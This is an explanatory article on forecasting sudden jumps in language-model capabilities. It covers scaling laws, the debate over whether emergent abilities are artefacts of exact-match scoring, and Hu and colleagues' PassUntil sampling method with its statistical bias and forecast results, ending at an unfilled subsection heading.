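# High-resolution evaluation for predicting language-model capabilities that appear suddenly

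## Emergent abilities, scaling laws and the resolution of a test

High-resolution evaluation is a set of methods for measuring language models' abilities more finely than ordinary tests do. Researchers use it on tasks where scores stay near zero, or near what guessing would earn, and then rise steeply as developers build larger models or train one model for longer. Such a rise is a capability jump, whatever its cause. Researchers hope that small gains come before the jump. If a fine enough test can detect those gains, developers could use small, cheap models to forecast the jump before paying to train a more expensive one.

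A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, which can be a word, a piece of a word, or a few characters. How text is split into tokens can be fairly arbitrary. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) notes that several current models have "147" as a single token, and *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-4's tokenizer has three different token sequences that spell "123".

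In pretraining, an optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal weights) to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token throughout a huge body of text. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the next token in held-out text (text not used in training). With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

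Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often don't change smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the two. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of eight models that OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). A typical question from the GPT-3 paper is "What is 556 plus 497?", with 1053 as the reference answer. The usual scoring rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters had accuracy under 1%. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model reached 80%.

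Scores on multiple-choice tests follow the same pattern from a higher baseline. On MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the chance level (the score that random guessing would get) is 25%. Ganguli and colleagues report that DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

These facts are compatible. Ganguli and colleagues compare them to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny fraction of what a model predicts. Suppose answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million of the held-out text. If the loss on those tokens suddenly fell from 5 to 0, the average would fall by 0.000005, too little to notice on the loss curve.

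### The loss scaling law

The smooth half of the puzzle has a formula. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$L = cN^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors. Researchers fit the positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$ to measured losses, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss falls as models grow. $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the text itself, since no model of any size can be certain which word a writer will choose next. Plotting $L - L_0$ against $N$ on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so a developer can fit the line on small models and extend it to forecast the loss of a large one.

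Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the early version of the law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their equation for model size had no $L_0$ term, although they expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. They estimated the exponent at about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. By that rule, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 18%. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose tenfold over the same range.

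Model size is only half of scale, since the amount of training text matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a law with a second term for data, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate the fit, gives as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ plays the part of $L_0$. A recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, lists the original fitted values, among them $E \approx 1.69$, $A \approx 406.4$ and $\alpha \approx 0.34$. With so much data that the last term vanishes, these values put the loss at about 2.04 for a model of 1 billion parameters, 1.85 for 10 billion and 1.76 for 100 billion. Each tenfold increase removes a little over half of what is left above $E$.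 (The exponents 0.34 and 0.076 belong to different formulas, so their sizes don't compare directly.)

Researchers often fold parameters and data into one number, training compute, which counts the arithmetic operations that go into training. A good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of 6 by counting operations. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, so the total is about six operations per parameter for every training token. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, close to the published figure of $3.14 \times 10^{23}$.

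### What counts as an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave sudden jumps in capability their name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As scale increases, they expect performance to stay near random up to some threshold and then rise well above random. Nobody, they add, could have predicted such an ability by extending the curve of the smaller models. Others have proposed different definitions, but researchers use this one most, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

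One of their examples is an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of more than 200 tests. The task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise above that level at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, with the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models do so at about $10^{23}$ operations, with 68 billion parameters.

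So the same task has two thresholds in two model families, and Wei and colleagues note that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability. They list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beats chance with 62 billion parameters while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion do not. They suggest better training data and changes in architecture as possible reasons. *Modular Arithmetic* reports 100% on simple addition for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a size at which GPT-3 could hardly add. The threshold for addition has therefore fallen far in parameters, but not in training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, by van Duijn and colleagues' count, so $6ND$ comes to about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, more than twice the compute of the largest GPT-3.

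The definition also depends on judgement. Two co-authors sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand into emergent and non-emergent, and they concede that "near-random" has no sharp boundary. A flat curve is also weak evidence about how larger models will perform. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, trained with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

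All these charts compare separate, finished models, but a score can also jump within a single training run. To see such a jump, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at particular training steps, as if each were a separate model. The best-known case is grokking, which researchers first observed in small networks learning tasks such as modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then begins to solve the new ones after much more training. Scores may jump at different steps in two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights.

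A sudden jump in ability during training can look like a sudden jump with model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Suppose every model in a family would learn addition abruptly at some point in its training, with larger models learning it sooner. If the developer trains them all on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, the models large enough to learn addition by then will score well and the rest will score zero. A chart of the finished models would show a threshold in size, and only checkpoints could show that it came from jumps during training.

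### Four ways in which a test can be too coarse

Hu and colleagues treat a test as a measurement of the real probability that a model completes a task. The test's resolution is the smallest difference in that probability it can detect. Resolution also applies to the horizontal axis of the chart, where it is the narrowest interval of scale or training that an evaluation can distinguish. Each of the four axes below has a method that refines its resolution.

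| Axis | Example of coarseness | Method that refines it |
|---|---|---|
| Score given to one answer | Exact match gives 1052 and 7 the same zero when the right answer is 1053. | Tracking the log-likelihood of the correct answer, the sum of the log-probabilities a model gives to the tokens of the reference answer |
| Number of answers or questions | A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will probably score zero on 100 questions with one try each. | Sampling many answers per question, as in Hu and colleagues' PassUntil procedure, which keeps drawing answers until a fixed number pass |
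| Spacing of model scales | The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the shape of the curve in that gap is a guess. | Fitting an observational scaling law, one formula for existing public models from many families |
| Spacing of checkpoints | With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, a rise that took 500 steps can look the same as one that took 9,000. | Evaluating many checkpoints, preferably from runs with several seeds |

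Log-likelihoods can show a model improving well before its answers become correct. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3-style models of increasing size to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right names. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. Exact match would show no progress on the second question until the largest models, but the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size.

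Wei and colleagues ran a similar check on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks with LaMDA. For models trained with less than roughly $10^{22}$ operations, the ordinary scores stayed close to random, while the loss on the target answers was already falling on all six tasks.

Sampling more answers per question measures the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, more finely without changing the scoring rule. If the pass rate rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test with 100 questions and one answer each will most likely record zero both before and after. Hu and colleagues drew up to 100,000 answers per question and could measure pass rates of around 1 in 100,000. They prefer this method to a smoother score, which may be only weakly related to the score people care about, such as whether a program runs correctly. Log-likelihood also covers only one reference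 answer in one tokenization, and a model may reach a correct answer by other paths. However, it takes much less computation, since the model only has to process the reference answer once.

Sampling works poorly on multiple-choice questions because a model with no ability still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On 100 of these questions, chance alone moves the score by about 4 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide the small early gains a forecaster wants to find. Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tasks where guessing earns nothing.

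### Three readings of a jump

A sudden rise in a score can have three explanations. It can be an artefact of measurement, where the pass rate climbed gradually all along but the test didn't detect the early gains. The change can be smooth but fast, so that even a very fine test shows a steep climb without a break. Or the model itself can change abruptly, with a new way of computing the answer taking over within a short stretch of scale or training.

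Van Duijn and colleagues recount the dispute over the claim that emergence is a product of the chosen metric. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved steadily on six tasks, which fits this claim. But on the three of those tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues also scored a different set of three written-answer tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. The choice of metric therefore explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it.

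Hu and colleagues' measurements support the view that performance on some tasks improves smoothly but fast. Their finely sampled curves rise without a break, but on several tasks they accelerate, and the standard scaling formula cannot fit those curves. Grokking is the usual candidate for an abrupt change inside a model, but Berti and colleagues doubt that benchmark curves can show whether such a change has occurred. They think an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense, and that the convincing evidence would be an internal mechanism that explains the ability.

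The readings have different implications for forecasting. If the jump is an artefact, a developer may need only a better test on small models, because the trend already exists and can be extended. A smooth but fast change is harder to forecast. Small models do carry a signal, but a forecaster who picks the wrong curve will predict the wrong date. Wei and colleagues could not predict the threshold from their loss curves even after seeing the early gains. An abrupt internal change may leave no trace in the scores of smaller models or earlier checkpoints. Testing models or checkpoints at closer intervals can narrow down where such a break happened, but a smooth line through the available points rules out only breaks that the intervals were small enough to detect.

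## How scoring rules and small test sets make gradual gains look sudden

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the best-known argument that capability jumps are artefacts of measurement. They argue that gradual improvement can look sudden and unpredictable when a scoring rule distorts it, a test has too few questions to measure weak models, or a chart includes too few large models.

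### Why exact match stays near zero

The argument begins with the loss scaling law, leaving out the irreducible loss for simplicity. If the loss on a token falls smoothly, the probability the model gives that token rises smoothly:

$$p(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a model with $N$ parameters gets one token of the answer right. Exact match needs every token to be right. If the answer has $k$ tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, then

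$$\text{exact match} = p^k = e^{-kcN^{-\alpha}}$$

A gentler rule would count the wrong tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the reference answer. If the output has the right length, the expected distance is about $k(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. For an answer of 10 tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same progress:

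| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes an average of two wrong tokens from a ten-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first step adds less than 3 percentage points to exact match, while the second adds 32. On an ordinary chart, the first step would be hard to see and the second would look like a jump.

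On the logarithmic scale that these charts use for model size, longer answers move the climb to the right without making it steeper. Under the formula, an answer ten times as long needs a model $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as large to reach the same score. That is 10 times as large if $\alpha$ is 1, and nearly 900 times as large if $\alpha$ is 0.34. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor, $k^{1/\alpha}$, for answers with $k$ fields that must all be correct. Because of this shift, a family of models that covers a limited range of sizes may show only the upper part of the curve for short answers, and a long flat stretch followed by a climb for long ones. In the AIhub interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda made the related point that the exponential can produce a jump even when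 the answer is a single token.

Multiplication can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick one option. There the cause would be a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case with a hidden score $Z_s$ that changes gradually with scale $s$, and a benchmark that reports only how often the score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

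Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden gains in capability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty in a short time. Similarly, on a two-option question, a model's score goes from 0 to 1 when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 49% to 51%. But the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same scale. If they cross at very different scales, the average climbs slowly.

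### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and that real models don't have the same error rate on every token. The multiplication doesn't depend on either assumption, because the probability of a whole answer is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues write it in this form. But calculating exact match from the average accuracy per token can give the wrong result.

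When a model gets 90% of tokens right on 10-token answers, its exact-match score depends on how the errors are spread across answers. If token errors are independent, the score is about 0.35. If a tenth of the answers are completely wrong and the rest are completely right, it is 0.9. If every answer contains exactly one wrong token, it is 0.

Differences in difficulty between questions also affect the score. Suppose the model gets each token right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. Applying the formula to the average probability of 0.7 gives an exact match of 0.03, but the real figure is 0.17 because the easy questions supply nearly all the correct answers. Scores on a test that mixes easy and hard questions will therefore start to rise earlier, and climb more gradually, than the formula suggests. The formula explains how a jump can arise, but it is a poor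 way to calculate the score on a particular test.

### What a score of zero leaves open

Small tests make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a true exact-match score of 0.001 has a probability of $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of getting nothing right on 100 questions. If it gets one right, its measured score is 1%, ten times the true score.

The rule of three estimates how high a model's true score could be when its measured score is zero. If the true score is $q$, the probability of failing all $n$ questions is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $q \approx 3/n$, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 100 failures, the true score could still be as high as about 3%. For a 10-token answer, that corresponds to getting each token right about 70% of the time. Models that all score zero on 100 questions could therefore be getting none, half, or more than two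 thirds of their tokens right. If the true score is 0.001, a researcher needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Giving partial credit for each correct token removes the distortion caused by all-or-nothing scoring and gets more information from the same test. A hundred 10-token answers contain 1,000 tokens, which is enough to measure a token accuracy of 50% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, if the errors are independent.

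### The GPT-3 arithmetic experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 models publicly available in March 2023, including InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion or 175 billion parameters. They multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

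The researchers first scored the same outputs in two ways. As models grew, performance on answers with four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved steadily under token edit distance. Because the outputs were the same, the scoring rule alone accounts for the difference.

They then generated more test questions and went back to exact match. All four models, including the smallest, now scored above chance on both tasks. Scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^k$ implies. The result from the larger test set matters more for forecasting because it shows a signal in small models on the score that people use.

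Berti and colleagues think these charts are weaker evidence than Schaeffer and colleagues claim. Some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and the match with the formula is judged only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. They also question the substitute metric, because an answer of 2724 to 4237 + 5487 may be only one token away from the correct 9724 but is wrong by 7,000. The charts from the larger test also have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

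The last objection is right about the size of the increase, but a logarithmic axis is the only practical way to show that small models score above zero. The gap in model sizes is a more serious weakness, since the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

### The BIG-Bench survey

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run most other model families, so they used published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if a jump reflected a real change in a model's ability, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They used an emergence score to find possible jumps, dividing the range of a family's results by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

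That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off, an emergence score of 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, so their emergence score is 8.5. That is far below the cut-off, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

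BIG-Bench includes the LaMDA models' outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in this rescoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that some reported jumps may be noise. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which multiply to about 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues report about a million). Among so many curves, a few will probably look sudden by chance.

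### Making jumps appear in vision models

In the third experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tried instead to create abrupt jumps by changing only the scoring rule. They used vision models because researchers hadn't reported such jumps in them.

The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the count rose suddenly for some cut-offs. They got similar results with transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classified handwritten characters, and with an older kind of image network that read handwritten digits. In both cases, accuracy on single images improved without a jump, but the score jumped when the network had to classify every image in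 a set correctly to earn a point.

These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps in language models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* weakened its claim accordingly. A preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some" of them and states that language models may have real emergent abilities.

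Two later papers support the narrower claim: *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token.

### A smooth curve and a forecast

The main objection is that users care about the score that jumps. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is weak evidence of whether the model can add. He agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar criticism in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected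 Skills?* She said that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so in her view the abilities are "still unpredictable".

In the AIhub interview, Miranda answers the first point by saying that people often do give partial credit. A teacher doesn't conclude that a student who forgot to carry a one can't do arithmetic. This is a good reason to use softer scores to find out what a model has learned. It is a weaker reason to use them when the output has to work, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

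The formula relates token accuracy to exact match, so a forecaster could measure token accuracy on small models, extend the trend to a larger one, and convert the result into an exact-match score. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for anyone who prefers exact match.

Converting token accuracy to exact match magnifies forecasting errors, however. If a forecaster predicts a token accuracy of 0.90, give or take 0.03, exact match on a 10-token answer could be anywhere from 25% to 48%. The forecaster also has to know which parts of a task must all go right. Windows on Theory points out that for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable steps, especially before a model has solved it. Wei notes that on some tasks, scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. The scoring rule can't turn steady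 improvement into such a decline, because $p^k$ always rises when $p$ does.

A smooth curve under some metric doesn't show that the target score could have been predicted in advance, because the curve describes models that researchers have already tested. To show that, researchers would have to forecast the target score from weaker models and then check the forecast against a stronger one. Schaeffer and colleagues provide good evidence of smooth curves on their arithmetic tasks, but they didn't fit their formula to the three smaller models and use it to forecast the score of the largest.

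A smooth curve can fit the whole jump in GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. The exact-match formula fits the scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion if $\alpha$ is about 0.93. With that value, it gives about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, which is consistent with the smaller models' scores of under 1%.

Now suppose a forecaster had only a 6-billion-parameter model and knew its true score was 0.5%. With $\alpha = 0.93$, the formula predicts roughly 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model. With $\alpha = 0.34$, the value Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to pretraining loss, it predicts about 19%. Both curves are smooth, and the forecaster can't tell from one measurement which is right.

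A second measurement on a smaller model could distinguish the two curves. At 1.3 billion parameters, the curve with the lower exponent gives about one correct answer in 7,000, while the other gives about one in 3 billion. A 100-question test would almost certainly record zero in either case. But if none of about 22,000 sampled answers were correct, that would be strong evidence against the lower exponent. PassUntil can supply that many samples without thousands of new questions.

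## Measuring small success rates by repeated sampling

### OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast a model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests that run each answer and check its output. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved the problems, fitted a curve to the results, and recorded its forecast for GPT-4 before training ended. Each smaller model had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

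The curve was a power law in training compute $C$, with fitted constants $a$ and $b$:

$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = aC^{-b}$$

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates across problems gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45%, but the mean logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3%. If the model never solves one of the problems, the mean is undefined because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

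OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The forecast thus covered problems that small models could already solve occasionally, and excluded the 15 where a capability jump would be most likely.

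OpenAI published too little about its method for outsiders to repeat the test. Hu and colleagues set out to build an open version that could also measure performance on problems small models almost never solve.

### How PassUntil works

PassUntil replaces a fixed number of attempts with a stopping rule. For each question, the evaluator does the following:

1. Sample one answer from the model and check it immediately.
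2. Keep sampling until $r$ answers have passed, where $r$ is a number chosen in advance.
3. Record $K$, the total number of answers drawn.
4. Report $r/K$ as the model's pass rate on that question.

The score for the whole test is the average of $r/K$ over its questions. The check can be a set of unit tests, a search for the right string in the output, or another model's verdict.

Hu and colleagues first tried plain repeated sampling on four small public models, using two BIG-Bench tasks. In Emoji Movie, the model names a film from a row of emojis, and in Date Understanding it works out a date from a short description. The models answered few questions correctly with one sample per question, but with 10,000 samples they answered most questions correctly at least once.

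A question with pass rate $p$ takes $r/p$ draws on average. With $r = 1$, a question that the model solves half the time takes an average of two draws, and one that it solves once in 100,000 tries takes 100,000. To limit computation, Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 draws on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tasks. A question that reaches the limit with no passes scores zero.

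The limit of 100,000 draws per question restricts how small a pass rate the method can reliably detect. If the true pass rate is 1 in 100,000, all 100,000 draws fail with probability $(1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000}$, or about 37%. A task of 20 questions can also require 2 million draws if the model passes none of the questions.

Repeated sampling is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests because more samples only measure the rate of lucky guesses more precisely. Written answers can also be right by luck, though much less often. In Emoji Movie, an output passes if it contains the film's title, and some titles are common words such as "it". Small and large models had similar pass rates on such questions because all of them sometimes produced the word by accident. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 Emoji Movie questions for this reason, and 3 of the 50 Date Understanding questions because the model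 could copy the answer from the prompt.

The checker needs to be equally strict. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a model with no ability will appear to have a pass rate of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test would rarely reveal that error, but PassUntil would record it as a small success rate.

### How accurate the estimate is

Hu and colleagues prove that $r/K$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate $p$, the value that makes the observed result most probable. The probability of $r$ passes and $K - r$ failures is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^{K-r}$, which is highest at $p = r/K$.

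A maximum-likelihood estimate can still be wrong on average, and with $r$ as low as 1 or 2 this one is. Neither the paper nor its appendix discusses this bias, but a short calculation shows its size. For $r = 1$, the chance that the first pass comes on draw $k$ is $p(1-p)^{k-1}$. The average estimate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p(1-p)^{k-1}}{k} = \frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

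For $r = 2$, the same kind of sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2}{K}\right] = 2p - \frac{2p^2\left[\ln(1/p) - (1-p)\right]}{(1-p)^2}$$

The table gives the results for several pass rates, ignoring the limit on draws.

| True pass rate | Average draws with $r = 1$ | Average estimate with $r = 1$ | Average estimate with $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
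| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0020 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.00012 | 0.000020 |

The bias comes from early lucky passes. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing within ten draws, and when it does, the estimate is at least 0.1. Unlucky runs can't offset these overestimates, because an estimate can't fall below zero. With $r = 1$, the average estimate is about seven times the true value at a pass rate of 0.001 and more than eleven times at 0.00001. With $r = 2$, it is about twice the true value for any small pass rate.

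For $r$ of at least 2, the evaluator can remove the bias by reporting $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead. This works because

$$\frac{r-1}{k-1}\binom{k-1}{r-1} = \binom{k-2}{r-2}$$

Substituting this into the average leaves $p$ times a sum of probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-1}{K-1}\right] = p\sum_{k=r}^{\infty}\binom{k-2}{r-2}p^{r-1}(1-p)^{k-r} = p$$

The correction needs no extra samples, but the estimate can still be imprecise. With $r = 2$ and a true pass rate of 0.001, the standard deviation of the estimate on one question is about 2.4 times the pass rate. Averaging over 100 equally hard questions reduces it to about 24% of the pass rate. A larger $r$ also reduces it, but the expected number of draws grows in proportion to $r$.

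The bias matters less for forecasting than the table suggests, as long as researchers score the small models and the target model in the same way, because they then predict the biased score and check the prediction against the biased score. But the fitted curve will not describe the true pass rate. With $r = 1$ and equally hard questions, the exponent in the task scaling law below comes out roughly 16% to 19% too high for pass rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20.

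### From the loss law to a task scaling law

To turn these measurements into a forecast, Hu and colleagues derive a task scaling law, a formula that gives the task score as a function of model size. Like Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, they apply the loss scaling law to each token of the correct answer and multiply the resulting probabilities, but they start by giving each token $i$ its own loss, $c_iN^{-\alpha_i} + L_{0i}$:

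$$PU \approx \prod_i \exp\left(-c_iN^{-\alpha_i} - L_{0i}\right)$$

$PU$ is the PassUntil score and $N$ is the number of parameters. The product simplifies under four assumptions:

- The loss on each answer token follows the scaling law, although researchers established the law for the average over large amounts of text.
- One way of writing the correct answer is much more likely than all the others together.
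- The irreducible loss $L_{0i}$ is zero, so a strong enough model would always pass.
- All the answer tokens have the same exponent $\alpha$.

The constants $c_i$ then add up to a single constant $c$, and

$$PU = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for exact match. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha\log N$$

A forecaster can fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

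The second assumption, that one correct answer dominates, is in tension with the case for sampling. Hu and colleagues prefer sampling to log-likelihoods partly because a question can have many correct answers. The assumption is probably fair for a date in a fixed format but poor for a program. The law is better treated as a plausible curve to test than as a consequence of the loss law.

The derivation also applies to a single question, and an average over easy and hard questions follows a different curve. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for one with 1.5 billion parameters. On another, the three smallest models never passed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. An average over the two would mostly reflect the first problem.

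Hu and colleagues therefore fitted the law in two ways. For the dataset-level fit, they averaged the scores and fitted one line to the averages. For the instance-level fit, they gave each question its own $c$ and $\alpha$, forecast each question separately, and averaged the forecasts.

### Testing the forecast

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from scratch, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained series 1 on code alone and series 2 on a mixture of code and general text, using 20 tokens of training data per parameter for every model. They then fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and used it to forecast the largest model's score.

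| Task and series | Actual score | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | +9.3% | 0.05987 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | +21.3% | 0.04402 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | +9.0% | 0.00352 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | −8.7% | 0.003112 | +19.3% |

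The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of the eight results. Fitting each question separately helped on three rows but more than doubled the error on Emoji Movie. Forecasts within about 20% are still useful when the target scores are as low as 0.3%, because a model with that success rate would usually score zero on a test of 41 or 47 questions with one attempt each.

The 0.05% match was also partly luck, because the measured score is not that precise. The HumanEval pass rates that Hu and colleagues report for two sample problems are all multiples of 1/1,600. Most of them cannot equal $r/K$ with $r$ of 1 or 2, so they probably come from 1,600 answers per problem. Even with that many answers to all 164 problems, random sampling could move the total score by up to about 0.8%.

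The forecasts also extrapolate only slightly beyond the fitted models. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest of them and about 2.5 times the training compute, whereas OpenAI forecast across a factor of at least 1,000 in compute. However, Hu and colleagues published their model sizes, training data and results for every task they forecast.

#### Questions that small models never pass

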